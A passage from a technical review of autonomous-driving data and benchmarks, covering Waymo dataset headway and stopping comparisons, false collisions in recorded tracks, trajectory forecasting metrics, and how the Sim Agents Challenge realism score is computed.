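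Zhang and colleagues compared the headways with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A p-value below 0.05 means that a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if both samples came from the same distribution.

| Who follows whom | Headways in Phoenix | Headways in the Waymo data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person behind a person | 110 | 1,788 | 0.125 |
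| An AV behind a person | 7 | 169 | 0.000 |
| A person behind an AV | 10 | 73 | 0.172 |

Only the AVs differed significantly. Their seven headways in Phoenix were all close to 2 seconds, shorter than any in the Waymo data. Seven is a small sample, but chance is not a plausible explanation. If all 176 headways were independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the seven from Phoenix would be the shortest is less than 1 in 900 billion.

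A change in Waymo's driving software could easily explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose the March 2023 version of the dataset because it was closest in time to their video, and they treated the two as coming from the same year. But that version only added detail to recordings that Waymo had released in March 2021, so its driving is at least 22 months older than the video. Some of it may also be manual driving, which the dataset doesn't label.

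The difference in headways is not significant for people driving behind other people, but this doesn't show that the two sets of headways match. With these sample sizes, the test detects a difference only if the cumulative shares are at least about 13 percentage points apart at some headway. For people driving behind AVs, the gap would have to be about 46 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the human headways in the Waymo data with measurements from traffic cameras at three American intersections, which Lin and Thomas published in 2005. Headways usually shorten towards the back of a queue, so the comparison is by position in the queue. The numbers in brackets are sample sizes.

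| Position in the queue | Lin and Thomas, mean headway | Waymo data, mean headway | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 s (470) | 2.89 s (1,031) | 0.000 |
| 3 | 2.11 s (448) | 2.49 s (448) | 0.000 |
| 4 | 1.99 s (430) | 2.15 s (207) | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1.89 s (409) | 2.17 s (70) | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1.86 s (393) | 2.21 s (23) | 0.033 |

The Waymo headways are longer at every position. The short recordings probably don't cause this, because they may end before the cars at the back of a slow queue reach the line, which would favour short headways.

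Smoothing is also unlikely to explain the difference of 0.58 seconds at the second position. If a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, averaging its position over one second shifts its recorded position forward by about 8 centimetres, which a car moving at 5 metres per second covers in less than 0.02 seconds. The recorded position of the car ahead shifts by a similar amount, so the headway between them hardly changes. The difference must come mainly from something else, such as the choice of intersections, changes in how people drive since 2005, or the way each team defined the moment of crossing.

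#### Stopping behind another car

For stopping, Zhang and colleagues took episodes in which an AV slowed to a halt within 4 metres of the vehicle ahead. They found 38 in Phoenix and 775 in the Waymo data. They divided the possible situations into 4,096 bins by the gap, the AV's speed and the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and counted how often the Waymo episodes moved from each bin to each of the others in a tenth of a second.

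These counts give a probability for every step of a Phoenix episode. The average was 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the Waymo episodes. Zhang and colleagues consider this difference inconclusive and put more weight on the geometric mean over each episode, which was below 0.3 in 5 of the 38 Phoenix episodes. They conclude from this, without a formal test, that some AVs in Phoenix behaved differently from those in the dataset.

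The comparison favours the Waymo episodes, because the probabilities come from them. A fair baseline would use scores from Waymo episodes that were left out when calculating the probabilities. The treatment of measurement error also lowers the Phoenix scores by spreading each Phoenix observation over several bins while leaving each Waymo observation in one.

The reported probabilities are also inconsistent with the paper's formula. The bins for the gap are 1 metre wide and the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, so no bin can receive more than about 26 per cent of an observation. The formula therefore cannot give any step a probability above about 0.26, but the reported average is 0.63. The calculation must have differed from the description, which makes the five low scores hard to interpret.

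#### Time-warping distances

Zhang and colleagues next measured how different the episodes were. Two drivers may brake in the same way but at slightly different moments, so the team used dynamic time warping. This method stretches and compresses time to line up two episodes as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences to give a distance between them.

Measurement error in the Phoenix tracks would increase these distances, and the team corrected for it by simulation and extrapolation. It added artificial error to the tracks, with the same variance as the real error and then with twice that variance, and watched how the distance grew. If $T_0$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances with no added error, one dose and two doses, a quadratic curve through the three points gives an estimate for error-free tracks of

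$$\hat{d} = 3T_0 - 3T_1 + T_2$$

Three points always fit a quadratic exactly, so the data can't show whether a quadratic is the right curve.

The team calculated the distance between every Phoenix episode and every Waymo episode ($38 \times 775 = 29{,}450$ distances), and between every pair of Waymo episodes (299,925 distances). The Phoenix-to-Waymo distances were 0.223 larger on average. To test whether chance could produce this difference, the team shuffled all the distances between the two groups 5,000 times, and no shuffle gave a difference as large.

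For lane changes, the team used 13 episodes from Phoenix and 200 from the Waymo data. Each episode lasted six seconds and had one vehicle ahead and another behind in the new lane. The distances between the two datasets were larger by 0.180 on average (p = 0.0086).

The shuffling makes both results look more certain than they are. Each Phoenix stopping episode appears in 775 of the distances, so one unusual stop makes all 775 large, but shuffling the distances treats them as separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where all the distances from one Phoenix episode are equal, the correct margin of error on their average would be about 28 times ($\sqrt{775}$) as wide as the test's. The team should have shuffled the episodes instead, by picking 38 of the 813 at random, calling them "Phoenix" and recalculating the difference. The 38 stops may not be independent either. Only 16 pairs of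 vehicles in the Phoenix data had a Waymo car following, so some pairs probably supplied several stops.

The lane-change result is the more fragile of the two, because a margin of error about 45 per cent wider would push its p-value above 0.05. The difference is also small. With 2,600 distances in one group and 19,900 in the other, a p-value of 0.0086 implies a difference of about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the individual distances. In a revised version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the size of the effect more than the p-value.

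Even a reliable difference in averages wouldn't support the paper's conclusion that the Phoenix driving lies outside the range of the Waymo data, because an unusual episode within the Waymo data is also further than average from the others. A more direct test would be to find the closest Waymo episode to each Phoenix one and check whether that distance is unusually large.

#### What could explain the differences

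The revised paper acknowledges that the two datasets differ in place, period and sensors, and that it can't attribute the differences to any one cause. The Phoenix data come from one metropolitan area during one month of dry weather, while the Waymo data come from six cities and from scenes that Waymo had searched for interactions.

Smoothing of other road users' tracks is a weak explanation for the stopping and lane-change results, because both concern the AV's own driving. Zhang and colleagues note that the AV's position comes from its satellite and inertial sensors and is about ten times as precise as the positions of surrounding vehicles. Smoothing by the lidar system would mainly affect the other vehicles' tracks in these episodes. The distances also don't isolate braking, because they combine it with gaps and speeds.

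The paper gives simulator developers good reason not to assume that the Waymo recordings represent current driverless cars, especially at traffic lights. It gives much weaker evidence that Waymo's labelling has removed abrupt human driving from the data. To test that, researchers would need to film the same cars from the air while a Waymo vehicle records them, and Zhang and colleagues call for such data.

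### Recorded cars that appear to collide or leave the road

Some errors are large enough to find without a second recording. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 random scenarios from Waymo's training set for recorded tracks that collided or left the road. On average, 4.2 per cent of the tracks contained a collision and 16.3 per cent went off the road.

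Nearly all of the collisions must be false, because 4.2 per cent is about 230,000 times the figure expected from the human rate of police-reported crashes. Unreported scrapes can't explain so large a difference. The boxes are probably slightly too large or out of place, so they overlap when road users pass close together.

The count covers only the road users that Waymo marks for prediction. Their tracks tend to be cleaner, and Cornelisse expects more false collisions among other road users. The training set has about 4.4 marked road users per scenario, so up to roughly 18 per cent of scenarios could contain at least one false collision. But the figure depends heavily on the method, and Stoler and colleagues found only 0.005 to 0.017 collisions per track in Waymo scenarios.

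Cornelisse also treats the off-road events as labelling errors, but some may be real. A driver who turns into a car park or pulls onto a verge may cross the road edge marked on the map. Others could come from an error in the map instead of the track. Someone would have to check a sample of these events to estimate how many are of each kind.

These errors matter for the Sim Agents Challenge because a simulator can lose marks for avoiding a collision that never happened. A developer who runs a private test can remove the affected scenarios, as Cornelisse did for part of the analysis. But false collisions are most likely where road users pass within centimetres of each other, so removing these scenarios also removes some of the tightest manoeuvres in the data. Reporting results with and without them is safer.

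The same count would be less informative for Argoverse 2, because the missing object sizes would add false collisions. A user can still check those tracks for sudden jumps, impossible accelerations, and cars that leave the drivable area.

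## Scoring a forecast, and why that does not test a simulator

Forecasting benchmarks measure how close a model's predictions come to what the recorded road users did. For each road user, the model submits up to six possible paths and a probability for each, and most scores reward having one path near the truth. This suits forecasting, where several futures are plausible and only one happens. But a simulator has to run the paths it generates, including the bad ones. The first Sim Agents Challenge showed that an accurate forecaster can produce very unrealistic traffic.

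### Distance, misses and probability

Let $y_t$ be a road user's recorded position at step $t$, and $\hat{y}^k_t$ its position on predicted path $k$. For a forecast of $T$ steps, the two basic measures are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \hat{y}^k_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert y_T - \hat{y}^k_T \rVert$$

Minimum average displacement error is the average distance between the predicted and true paths over the whole forecast. Minimum final displacement error is the distance between them at the last step. Both use only the closest of the six predicted paths.

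The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the six endpoints is close enough to the true one. In Argoverse 2, "close enough" means within 2 metres in any direction. Waymo allows more error along the road than across it, and more for longer forecasts:

| Time of forecast | Allowed error across the road | Allowed error along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
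| 8 s | 3 m | 6 m |

These limits apply to road users initially moving faster than 11 metres per second. They are half as large for those initially moving slower than 1.4 metres per second, and rise linearly between the two speeds, according to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page.

Argoverse 2 ranks entries by brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty if the model gave the closest path a low probability. If path $k^*$ has the closest endpoint and the model gave it probability $p_{k^*}$, then

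$$\text{brier-minFDE} = \lVert y_T - \hat{y}^{k^*}_T \rVert + (1 - p_{k^*})^2$$

Suppose a car drives straight through a junction and a model predicts these six endpoints. The errors of paths A and B are entirely along the road.

| Path | Probability | Error at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight on, slightly too fast | 0.35 | 3.5 m |
| B: straight on | 0.30 | 1.2 m |
| C: straight on, then braking | 0.15 | 9 m |
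| D: right turn | 0.10 | 21 m |
| E: left turn | 0.07 | 24 m |
| F: U-turn | 0.03 | 40 m |

Path B is the closest, so minFDE is 1.2 metres, and the forecast isn't a miss in Argoverse 2. The penalty is $(1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.49$, which makes brier-minFDE $1.2 + 0.49 = 1.69$. If the model had given path B a probability of 0.6, the score would have been 1.36. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so even a very poor probability adds no more to the score than an extra metre of error would.

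### Waymo's ranking score

Waymo ranks entries by a form of mean average precision (mAP), a measure from research on detecting objects in images. It sorts road users into eight groups by the shape of their true path: standing still, going straight, and veering slightly, turning or making a U-turn to the left or right. Within each group, it goes through all the predictions from most to least confident. At each point, precision is the share of predictions so far that were hits, and recall is the share of road users with a hit so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean over the eight groups, so the group for a rare U-turn counts as much as the one for driving straight.

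Only one prediction per road user can count as a hit. Standard mAP counts any further prediction within the limits as an error, but soft mAP, which is used for the ranking, ignores it. The final score averages the results at three, five and eight seconds, and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

The six endpoints above illustrate how average precision is calculated for a single car at eight seconds. If the car started at more than 11 metres per second, Waymo allows 6 metres of error along the road. Path A, the most confident prediction, is a hit, and the average precision is 1. If the car started almost from rest, the limit is 3 metres. Path A misses and path B hits, so precision is one in two when recall reaches 100 per cent, and the average precision is 0.5.

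The two benchmarks favour different sets of predicted paths. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) explains that a model can lower its minFDE by placing several paths close together where the road user will most likely go. Soft mAP gives no credit for the extra paths, so it favours spreading them out. Many Waymo entrants generate 64 candidate paths and delete those that end near a path with higher confidence. When Knoche and colleagues applied DONUT, a strong Argoverse 2 model, to Waymo's data without changing how it was trained, its soft mAP was extremely poor.

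Even combining several copies of a model can improve one score and worsen the other. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that this improved their model's soft mAP on Waymo's test set from 0.449 to 0.474 but worsened its minFDE from 1.08 to 1.18 metres.

The number of paths a model submits also affects its score. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as a model submitted more paths, since an extra guess cannot worsen it. But mAP peaked at three paths for forecasts of three and five seconds, and at six paths for eight seconds.

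### Scoring two road users together

For interacting pairs, the model submits up to six joint predictions, each with a path for both road users. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page defines the final error as

$$\text{minFDE} = \frac{1}{2}\min_k \sum_{j=1}^{2} \lVert y_{j,T} - \hat{y}^k_{j,T} \rVert$$

where $j$ identifies the road user. The same prediction $k$ has to serve for both. Suppose one joint prediction is 1 metre off for the first car and 9 metres off for the second, and another is 9 metres off for the first and 1 metre off for the second. Scored separately, each car has an error of 1 metre. Scored jointly, the error is 5 metres, because neither prediction got both cars right. The miss rate and mAP follow the same rule, so a joint prediction is a hit only if both road users are within their limits.

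Argoverse 2 has a similar test for all the scored agents in a scenario. The model predicts several "worlds", each with one path per agent, and the benchmark scores each world as a whole.

Waymo also reports an overlap rate, the share of predictions in which a road user's box touches another road user's. Waymo checks only the most confident prediction, mostly against the recorded paths of other road users, so the rate does not measure collisions on the other five predicted paths.

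### How far the benchmarks have moved

The table compares results on Argoverse 2's single-agent test. The first two rows come from Wilson and colleagues, and the last two come from Wang, Pan and Liu (2026), in *IMR*. The WIMP result comes from an early version of the data and covers only vehicles, buses and motorcyclists.

| Model | minFDE, most probable path | minFDE, best of six | Miss rate | brier-minFDE |
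|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMP, baseline at release | 7.71 m | 2.90 m | 0.42 | Not reported |
| BANet, leader in December 2022 | 4.61 m | 1.36 m | 0.19 | 1.92 |
| LOF, published in 2024 | 3.63 m | 1.07 m | 0.12 | 1.63 |
| IMR, July 2026 | 3.54 m | 1.08 m | 0.12 | 1.63 |

This test is close to saturated. IMR combines ten trained copies of a model and only ties a method from two years earlier. Later gains will also be harder to trust because the futures in the test set are now public.

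Almost all the progress since 2022 has been in reducing distance error. Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE leaves the average probability penalty, which was 0.56 for BANet and is 0.55 for IMR. A model that gave all six paths equal probability would have a penalty of $(5/6)^2 = 0.69$, so the leading models aren't much better than that at picking out the closest path. One likely reason is the clustering that minFDE encourages. If three paths end within a metre of each other, which one is closest is partly luck, so no model can predict it reliably. But a simulator depends on good probabilities, and this score gives little sign that they have improved.

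IMR leads the multi-agent test with an average brier-minFDE of 1.59, slightly better than the 1.65 scored by QCNeXt, a model from 2023. QCNeXt still has the lower distance error (1.02 metres against 1.08) and the lower miss rate, so IMR's lead comes from better probabilities.

Scores on Waymo's tests have more room to improve. At release, the best baseline of Ettinger and colleagues, which used a fairly simple neural network for sequences called an LSTM, had an mAP of 0.24 for vehicles at eight seconds. Zhou and colleagues list a soft mAP of 0.497 for the leading entry on the 2024 benchmark, MTR v3, which also uses lidar. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the later one averages over three forecast times and all types of road user. In July 2026, Knoche and colleagues reported the best results yet on all of this benchmark's measures. They trained the DONUT model to assign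 a high probability to the recorded future, rather than to get one path close to it, and then chose the six paths that suit each measure.

For interacting pairs, Waymo's own LSTM baseline appears in the same results as recent models, so the comparison is fair:

| Model | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's LSTM baseline | 0.069 | 0.775 | 5.03 m |
| IMPACT | 0.272 | 0.432 | 2.27 m |
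| Parallel ModeSeq, 2025 winner | 0.298 | 0.378 | 1.69 m |

Parallel ModeSeq's final error was a quarter lower than that of IMPACT, the next best model on soft mAP, which suggests the benchmark is not saturated. But nobody knows the best possible score on either dataset. Even a perfect model would sometimes miss, because two drivers can approach a junction identically and then turn different ways.

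### What a forecasting score leaves out

In the six-endpoint example, suppose the model replaces every path except B with one that drives through a building. As long as B is still the closest and has a probability of 0.3, minFDE, the miss rate and brier-minFDE don't change. But a simulator that chose paths according to their probabilities would send the car through the building in 70 per cent of rollouts. Waymo's mAP would penalise this more, since a confident wrong prediction lowers precision, but low-confidence errors have little effect on it. Some researchers therefore measure plausibility separately. *LAMP* (2026), for example, reports how often predicted paths stay in the drivable area and whether they follow the permitted connections between lanes.

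Forecasting benchmarks also score few of the road users in a scene. Argoverse 2's single-agent test scores one track out of an average of 73, and Waymo's scores at most eight road users, whereas the Sim Agents Challenge requires entrants to simulate up to 128. If a model predicts six paths separately for each of 20 road users, there are $6^{20}$ combinations (about 3.7 quadrillion), many of which contain collisions. MTR+++, a 2023 Sim Agents entry inspired by the forecasting model MTR, had to search for combinations without collisions. It also had to recalculate the direction each car faced, because MTR predicted it inaccurately. Waymo's forecasting test wouldn't reveal that fault, because a submission contains only two positions per second and no headings.

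A forecast can also be right about each road user but wrong about how their movements relate. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested whether this affects planning. The test used a model that predicts joint futures for Argoverse 2 scenarios. In one such future, the AV might go while a crossing car yields, and in another the AV might wait while the car goes. Wang then made a second version of the forecast by pairing each of the AV's learned paths with every learned traffic future, which added cases where both go. Each road user kept the same paths and probabilities, so any score that treats road users separately was identical for the two versions.

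A planner chose a different path for the AV in 3.0 per cent of 43,968 comparisons. The share rose to 8.1 per cent when the planner gave more weight to futures in which the AV's predicted path was close to the one it was considering. Two forecasts with identical scores for every road user can therefore lead to different decisions. Most decisions stayed the same, even though Wang had favoured scenarios with a lot of interaction. The experiment couldn't establish which version led to better driving, partly because recorded traffic can't react to a new choice by the AV.

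### Displacement error and realism in the 2023 results

The first Sim Agents Challenge reported displacement errors alongside the realism score, which measures how probable the recorded behaviour is among an entry's simulated futures. Each entry submitted 32 rollouts per scenario. ADE is the average error over all 32, and minADE is the error of the rollout closest to the recording. The table shows the six most realistic entries from Montali and colleagues' results, along with a baseline in which every road user keeps a constant velocity.

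| Entry | Realism (higher is better) | ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.86 m | 1.67 m |
| MVTA | 0.636 | 3.93 m | 1.87 m |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.13 m | 1.68 m |
| Wayformer, replanning twice a second | 0.575 | 2.50 m | 2.50 m |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 0.533 | 5.29 m | 2.05 m |
| CAD | 0.531 | 3.33 m | 2.31 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.92 m | 7.92 m |

MVTE had the best realism score, although its ADE was 82 per cent higher than that of MTR+++. Among the six leading entries, the rank correlation between low ADE and high realism is about zero. For minADE it is 0.77, so minADE is a better guide to realism, as Montali and colleagues also observe. But six entries is a small sample, and MVTE is a variant of MVTA. Over all twelve entries, including the crude baselines, the correlation for ADE rises to 0.83. Displacement error is therefore useful for identifying a terrible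 simulator but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

ADE can favour the less realistic simulator. Suppose a share $p$ of drivers, more than half, go straight on at a fork, the rest turn left, and the two paths are on average $D$ metres apart. A simulator that always goes straight has an average error of $(1-p)D$. A simulator with the correct proportions picks the wrong branch more often, and its average error is $2p(1-p)D$, which is $2p$ times as large. If 70 per cent of drivers go straight and the paths are 20 metres apart, the errors are 6 metres for the simulator that never turns and 8.4 metres for the realistic one.

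The minADE of 32 rollouts doesn't have this fault, because a realistic simulator will almost certainly produce at least one left turn. But a simulator in which half the drivers turn left will also produce one, and its minADE will be just as low. This is because minADE depends on whether the right future is among the rollouts, and hardly at all on how often it occurs.

### One forecaster at two replanning rates

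These displacement errors come from simulations, so they don't directly show what happens when a good forecaster is used as a sim agent. Waymo tested this with Wayformer, one of its forecasting models. Wayformer predicts a path for each road user, the simulator moves everyone along their paths for a short time, and the model then predicts again from the new positions. Montali and colleagues varied how often the model made new predictions. In one version, every road user took its most probable path, so the 32 rollouts were identical. In another, they drew each road user's path at random according to the model's probabilities.

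| Choice of path | Replans per second | Realism | Collision sub-score | Road-departure sub-score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 2 | 0.575 | 0.870 | 0.866 | 2.50 m |
| Most probable | 10 | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.305 | 6.82 m |
| Random | 10 | 0.421 | 0.635 | 0.413 | 6.87 m |

Replanning ten times a second instead of twice cut Wayformer's realism score by 41 per cent, to 0.338. That was barely above the 0.324 scored by a baseline that kept everyone at constant velocity with some random noise. Choosing paths at random helped Wayformer, because the score rewards variety, but more frequent replanning hurt that version too.

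The forecaster was the same at both rates, so its forecasting score cannot explain the difference. The likely cause is its open-loop training. At ten replans a second, the model receives its own output about 80 times in eight seconds instead of 16, and each small error can lead to another. It also has more chances to switch its prediction of where a car is going. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

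Less frequent replanning makes such a model look more realistic, but also slower to react. MTR+++ replanned only once every two seconds, so it didn't fully meet the challenge's closed-loop rules. In two seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres without responding to anything the AV does. MVTA and MVTE, the only entries trained in closed loop, replanned every tenth of a second and still came first.

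## Scoring a simulator against the Waymo recordings

The Sim Agents Challenge measures how probable the recorded behaviour is among a simulator's rollouts. It does this for ten features of the traffic, such as speed and collisions, and combines the results into the realism score. The best published entries reach about 0.786 under the current metrics. Submitting the recorded future itself would score only about 0.83, so a realism score means little without such reference points, which change whenever Waymo revises its metrics.

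### What an entrant submits

For each test scenario, the entrant receives the map, the traffic signals and 1.1 seconds of every road user's movement. The simulator must then produce 32 rollouts of the next eight seconds, each with 80 steps. The rollouts must include every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian with a valid measurement at the last step before the simulation starts, up to 128 including the AV. A scenario with 128 road users therefore needs 32 × 80 × 128 = 327,680 simulated states, each giving the three coordinates of a box's centre and its heading.

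The rule that the AV and the other road users move independently at each step, given the same past, requires separate models for the AV and the surrounding traffic. Let $A_t$ be the AV's position at step $t$, $W_t$ the positions of everyone else, and $c$ the information given at the start. A valid simulator has the form

$$p(A_{1:T}, W_{1:T} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(A_t \mid A_{<t}, W_{<t}, c)\; q(W_t \mid A_{<t}, W_{<t}, c)$$

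where $\pi$ is the AV's model and $q$ is the traffic model. The AV counts towards the score in the same way as the other road users.

In 2024, Waymo lowered the minimum rate of new predictions under its closed-loop rule from ten a second to one, with interpolation allowed between predictions. Entrants run the simulation themselves and upload only the resulting tracks, which don't show how a model produced them. Waymo therefore checks compliance with this rule and the rule about separate models by reading code and reports and talking to entrants. Each entrant may submit to the test set three times in 30 days, which limits how closely a model can be tuned to it.

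The score covers only some of the simulated road users. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the official test favours those with a long enough valid recording of their later movements. It also leaves out 400 of the 44,920 test scenarios, mostly because they contain more objects than one of Waymo's file formats can hold.

### From rollouts to a likelihood

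The evaluation software handles one feature of one road user at a time. For speed, it calculates how fast the road user is moving at each of the 80 steps in each of the 32 rollouts, which gives 2,560 values. It sorts these into a histogram, and the share of values in each bin becomes the simulator's probability for that range of speeds. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bins as 20.

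The software then finds the bin that contains the recorded speed at step $t$ and takes the negative logarithm of its probability, $\text{NLL}_t$. The road user's sub-score for speed is

$$m = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t v_t\,\text{NLL}_t}{\sum_t v_t}\right)$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the recording has a valid measurement at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the simulator gave to the recorded speeds. An empty bin would make the logarithm infinite, so the software adds 0.1 to the count in every bin.

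Suppose a recorded car slows for a junction, and a simulator produces the following speeds for it. The numbers are invented, and the bins are wider than those used in real scoring.

| Speed | Simulated values | Simulator's probability | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m/s | 256 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4–8 m/s | 512 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 8–12 m/s | 1,280 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 12–16 m/s | 512 | 0.20 | 10 |

The recorded car spends 30 steps in bins with a probability of 0.2 each and 50 steps in the bin with a probability of 0.5. The sub-score is $(0.2^{30} \times 0.5^{50})^{1/80} = 0.355$. Speed has a weight of 0.05, so it adds $0.05 \times 0.355 = 0.018$ to the total.

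Collisions and off-road driving are scored differently, because each rollout has a single yes-or-no result for each road user. The sub-score is the share of rollouts whose result matches the recording. If the recorded car never collides and the simulated one collides in 2 of 32 rollouts, the sub-score is 30/32, or about 0.94. With a weight of 0.25, those two collisions lower the car's total score by 0.016, almost as much as its entire speed sub-score contributes.

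### Pooling over time

In the speed example, the histogram pools all 80 steps, so it makes no difference when the car drove at each speed. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver would not score lower for doing the same thing as the recorded driver slightly earlier or later. Cornelisse and Ahmadi and colleagues describe the same pooling. Waymo's web page instead suggests a separate histogram of the 32 samples "at each step for each object".

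The scores of the logged oracle, which submits the true future 32 times, show that the histograms pool samples across steps. If every step had its own histogram, all 32 of the oracle's samples would fall in the correct bin every time. With 20 bins and 0.1 added to each, the sub-score would be 32.1/34, or 0.94. The oracle's actual sub-scores in 2023 were much lower, at 0.561 for speed and 0.330 for acceleration.

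Accounts also differ on how the probabilities are averaged. Montali and colleagues average their logarithms and then take the exponential. Ahmadi and colleagues give a formula that does this across all scored road users and steps together. Cornelisse describes taking the exponential first and then averaging the probabilities.

Whether the probabilities are averaged before or after taking logarithms can change which simulator scores higher. In the speed example, averaging the probabilities would give 0.469 to a simulator that reproduced the recorded speeds exactly and 0.625 to one whose car always drove at 8 to 12 metres per second. Averaging the logarithms first gives the exact simulator 0.406 and the other about 0.02. Anyone who writes their own version of the test should therefore average the logarithms.

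### The features and their weights

The realism score is a weighted average of the sub-scores. If $m_{ij}$ is the sub-score for feature $j$ in scenario $i$, and there are $N$ scenarios, then

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The formula printed by Montali and colleagues also divides by the number of features, which was nine in 2023. This must be a slip, because it would reduce the logged oracle's score to 0.08. Adding up its published sub-scores with weights of 0.18 for collisions and off-road driving and 0.09 for everything else gives 0.722, exactly the published total.

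*Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the ten weights used since 2025. The table shows how they combine for SMART-R1, the paper's simulator.

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1's sub-score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.3867 | 0.0193 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.4078 | 0.0204 |
| Angular speed | 0.05 | 0.5215 | 0.0261 |
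| Angular acceleration | 0.05 | 0.6614 | 0.0331 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.3917 | 0.0392 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.9709 | 0.2427 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.8303 | 0.0830 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.6820 | 0.0341 |
| Off-road driving | 0.25 | 0.9554 | 0.2388 |
| Red-light violation | 0.05 | 0.9817 | 0.0491 |
| Realism score | 1.00 | | 0.7858 |

Results often appear in three groups: the first four features are kinematic, the next three interactive and the last three map-based.

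The kinematic features come from changes in position and heading between steps. Speed has no sign, so a car reversing at 5 metres per second gets the same speed score as one driving forwards at the same speed. None of the ten features compares a car's heading with its direction of travel, so a car could slide sideways along its lane at a normal speed without directly losing marks.

The distance to the nearest object is negative when two objects overlap. The distance to the road edge is negative inside the road and positive outside it. Time to collision applies to a vehicle following another and assumes both keep their current speeds. A vehicle commits a red-light violation when it passes through a junction on red. Because the test futures are hidden, entrants don't know when the lights will change during the eight seconds, and a simulated driver may have to guess.

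### Why the true future does not score 1

The recorded car in the speed example spent 25 per cent of its time at 4 to 8 metres per second, 62.5 per cent at 8 to 12 and 12.5 per cent at 12 to 16. A simulator that reproduced these shares exactly would have a sub-score of 0.406, because no single bin can have a probability of 1 if the car's speed changes. In general, if $\alpha_k$ is the share of recorded steps in bin $k$, the highest possible sub-score is

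$$m_{\max} = \prod_k \alpha_k^{\alpha_k}$$

The highest possible score is 0.2 for a car that divides its time equally between five bins and 1 for a parked car that stays in one bin, so the ceiling depends on how much people's behaviour varies in the chosen scenarios. For the yes-or-no features, the ceiling is 1 because the oracle always matches the recording.

Montali and colleagues calculate the realism score from the shares in a histogram, which can't exceed 1. With their formula, no simulator can outscore the oracle on a given set of scenarios, apart from tiny effects of the 0.1 added to each bin. Cornelisse writes that the score has no natural upper bound and isn't guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1. That would be a fair concern if the test used probability densities, which can exceed 1.

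A perfectly realistic simulator would score lower than the oracle. Suppose half of all drivers in some situation would stop and half would drive on, and the two speeds fall in different bins. A simulator that reproduces these proportions gives the recorded speed half the probability that the oracle gives it, whichever driver was recorded, so its speed sub-score is half the oracle's. Nobody knows how much this lowers the score over the whole test set, because nobody has a perfectly realistic simulator to submit.

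### Reference scores from 2023

Montali and colleagues published sub-scores for two crude baselines, for the winning entry (MVTE) and for the logged oracle. The random baseline places every road user about a metre from the AV, so everyone collides.

| Feature | Random | Constant velocity | MVTE | Logged oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
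| Angular speed | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Off-road driving | 0.287 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Realism score | 0.155 | 0.287 | 0.645 | 0.722 |

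Sub-scores aren't directly comparable because each has its own range. MVTE scored 0.832 for time to collision and 0.481 for angular acceleration. But even the random baseline scored 0.734 for time to collision, probably because most road users aren't following anyone and so have no time to collision to measure. MVTE's angular acceleration score was almost as good as the oracle's.

The gap between MVTE and the oracle was 0.077. Collisions and off-road driving accounted for 0.036 of it, and speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object accounted for most of the rest.

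### How the metrics have changed

Waymo has revised the metrics three times:

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | More accurate detection of collisions and off-road driving |
| March 2024 | Smoother estimates of speed and acceleration; rounded capsules instead of boxes in the collision check; better off-road detection near overpasses; new histogram bins |
| 2025 | Red-light violations added; time to collision limited to vehicles |

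The first revision raised most scores. Waymo had already decided the 2023 contest using the original version, and it keeps those results on a separate page, *Sim Agents (v0)*. This section uses the revised 2023 scores.

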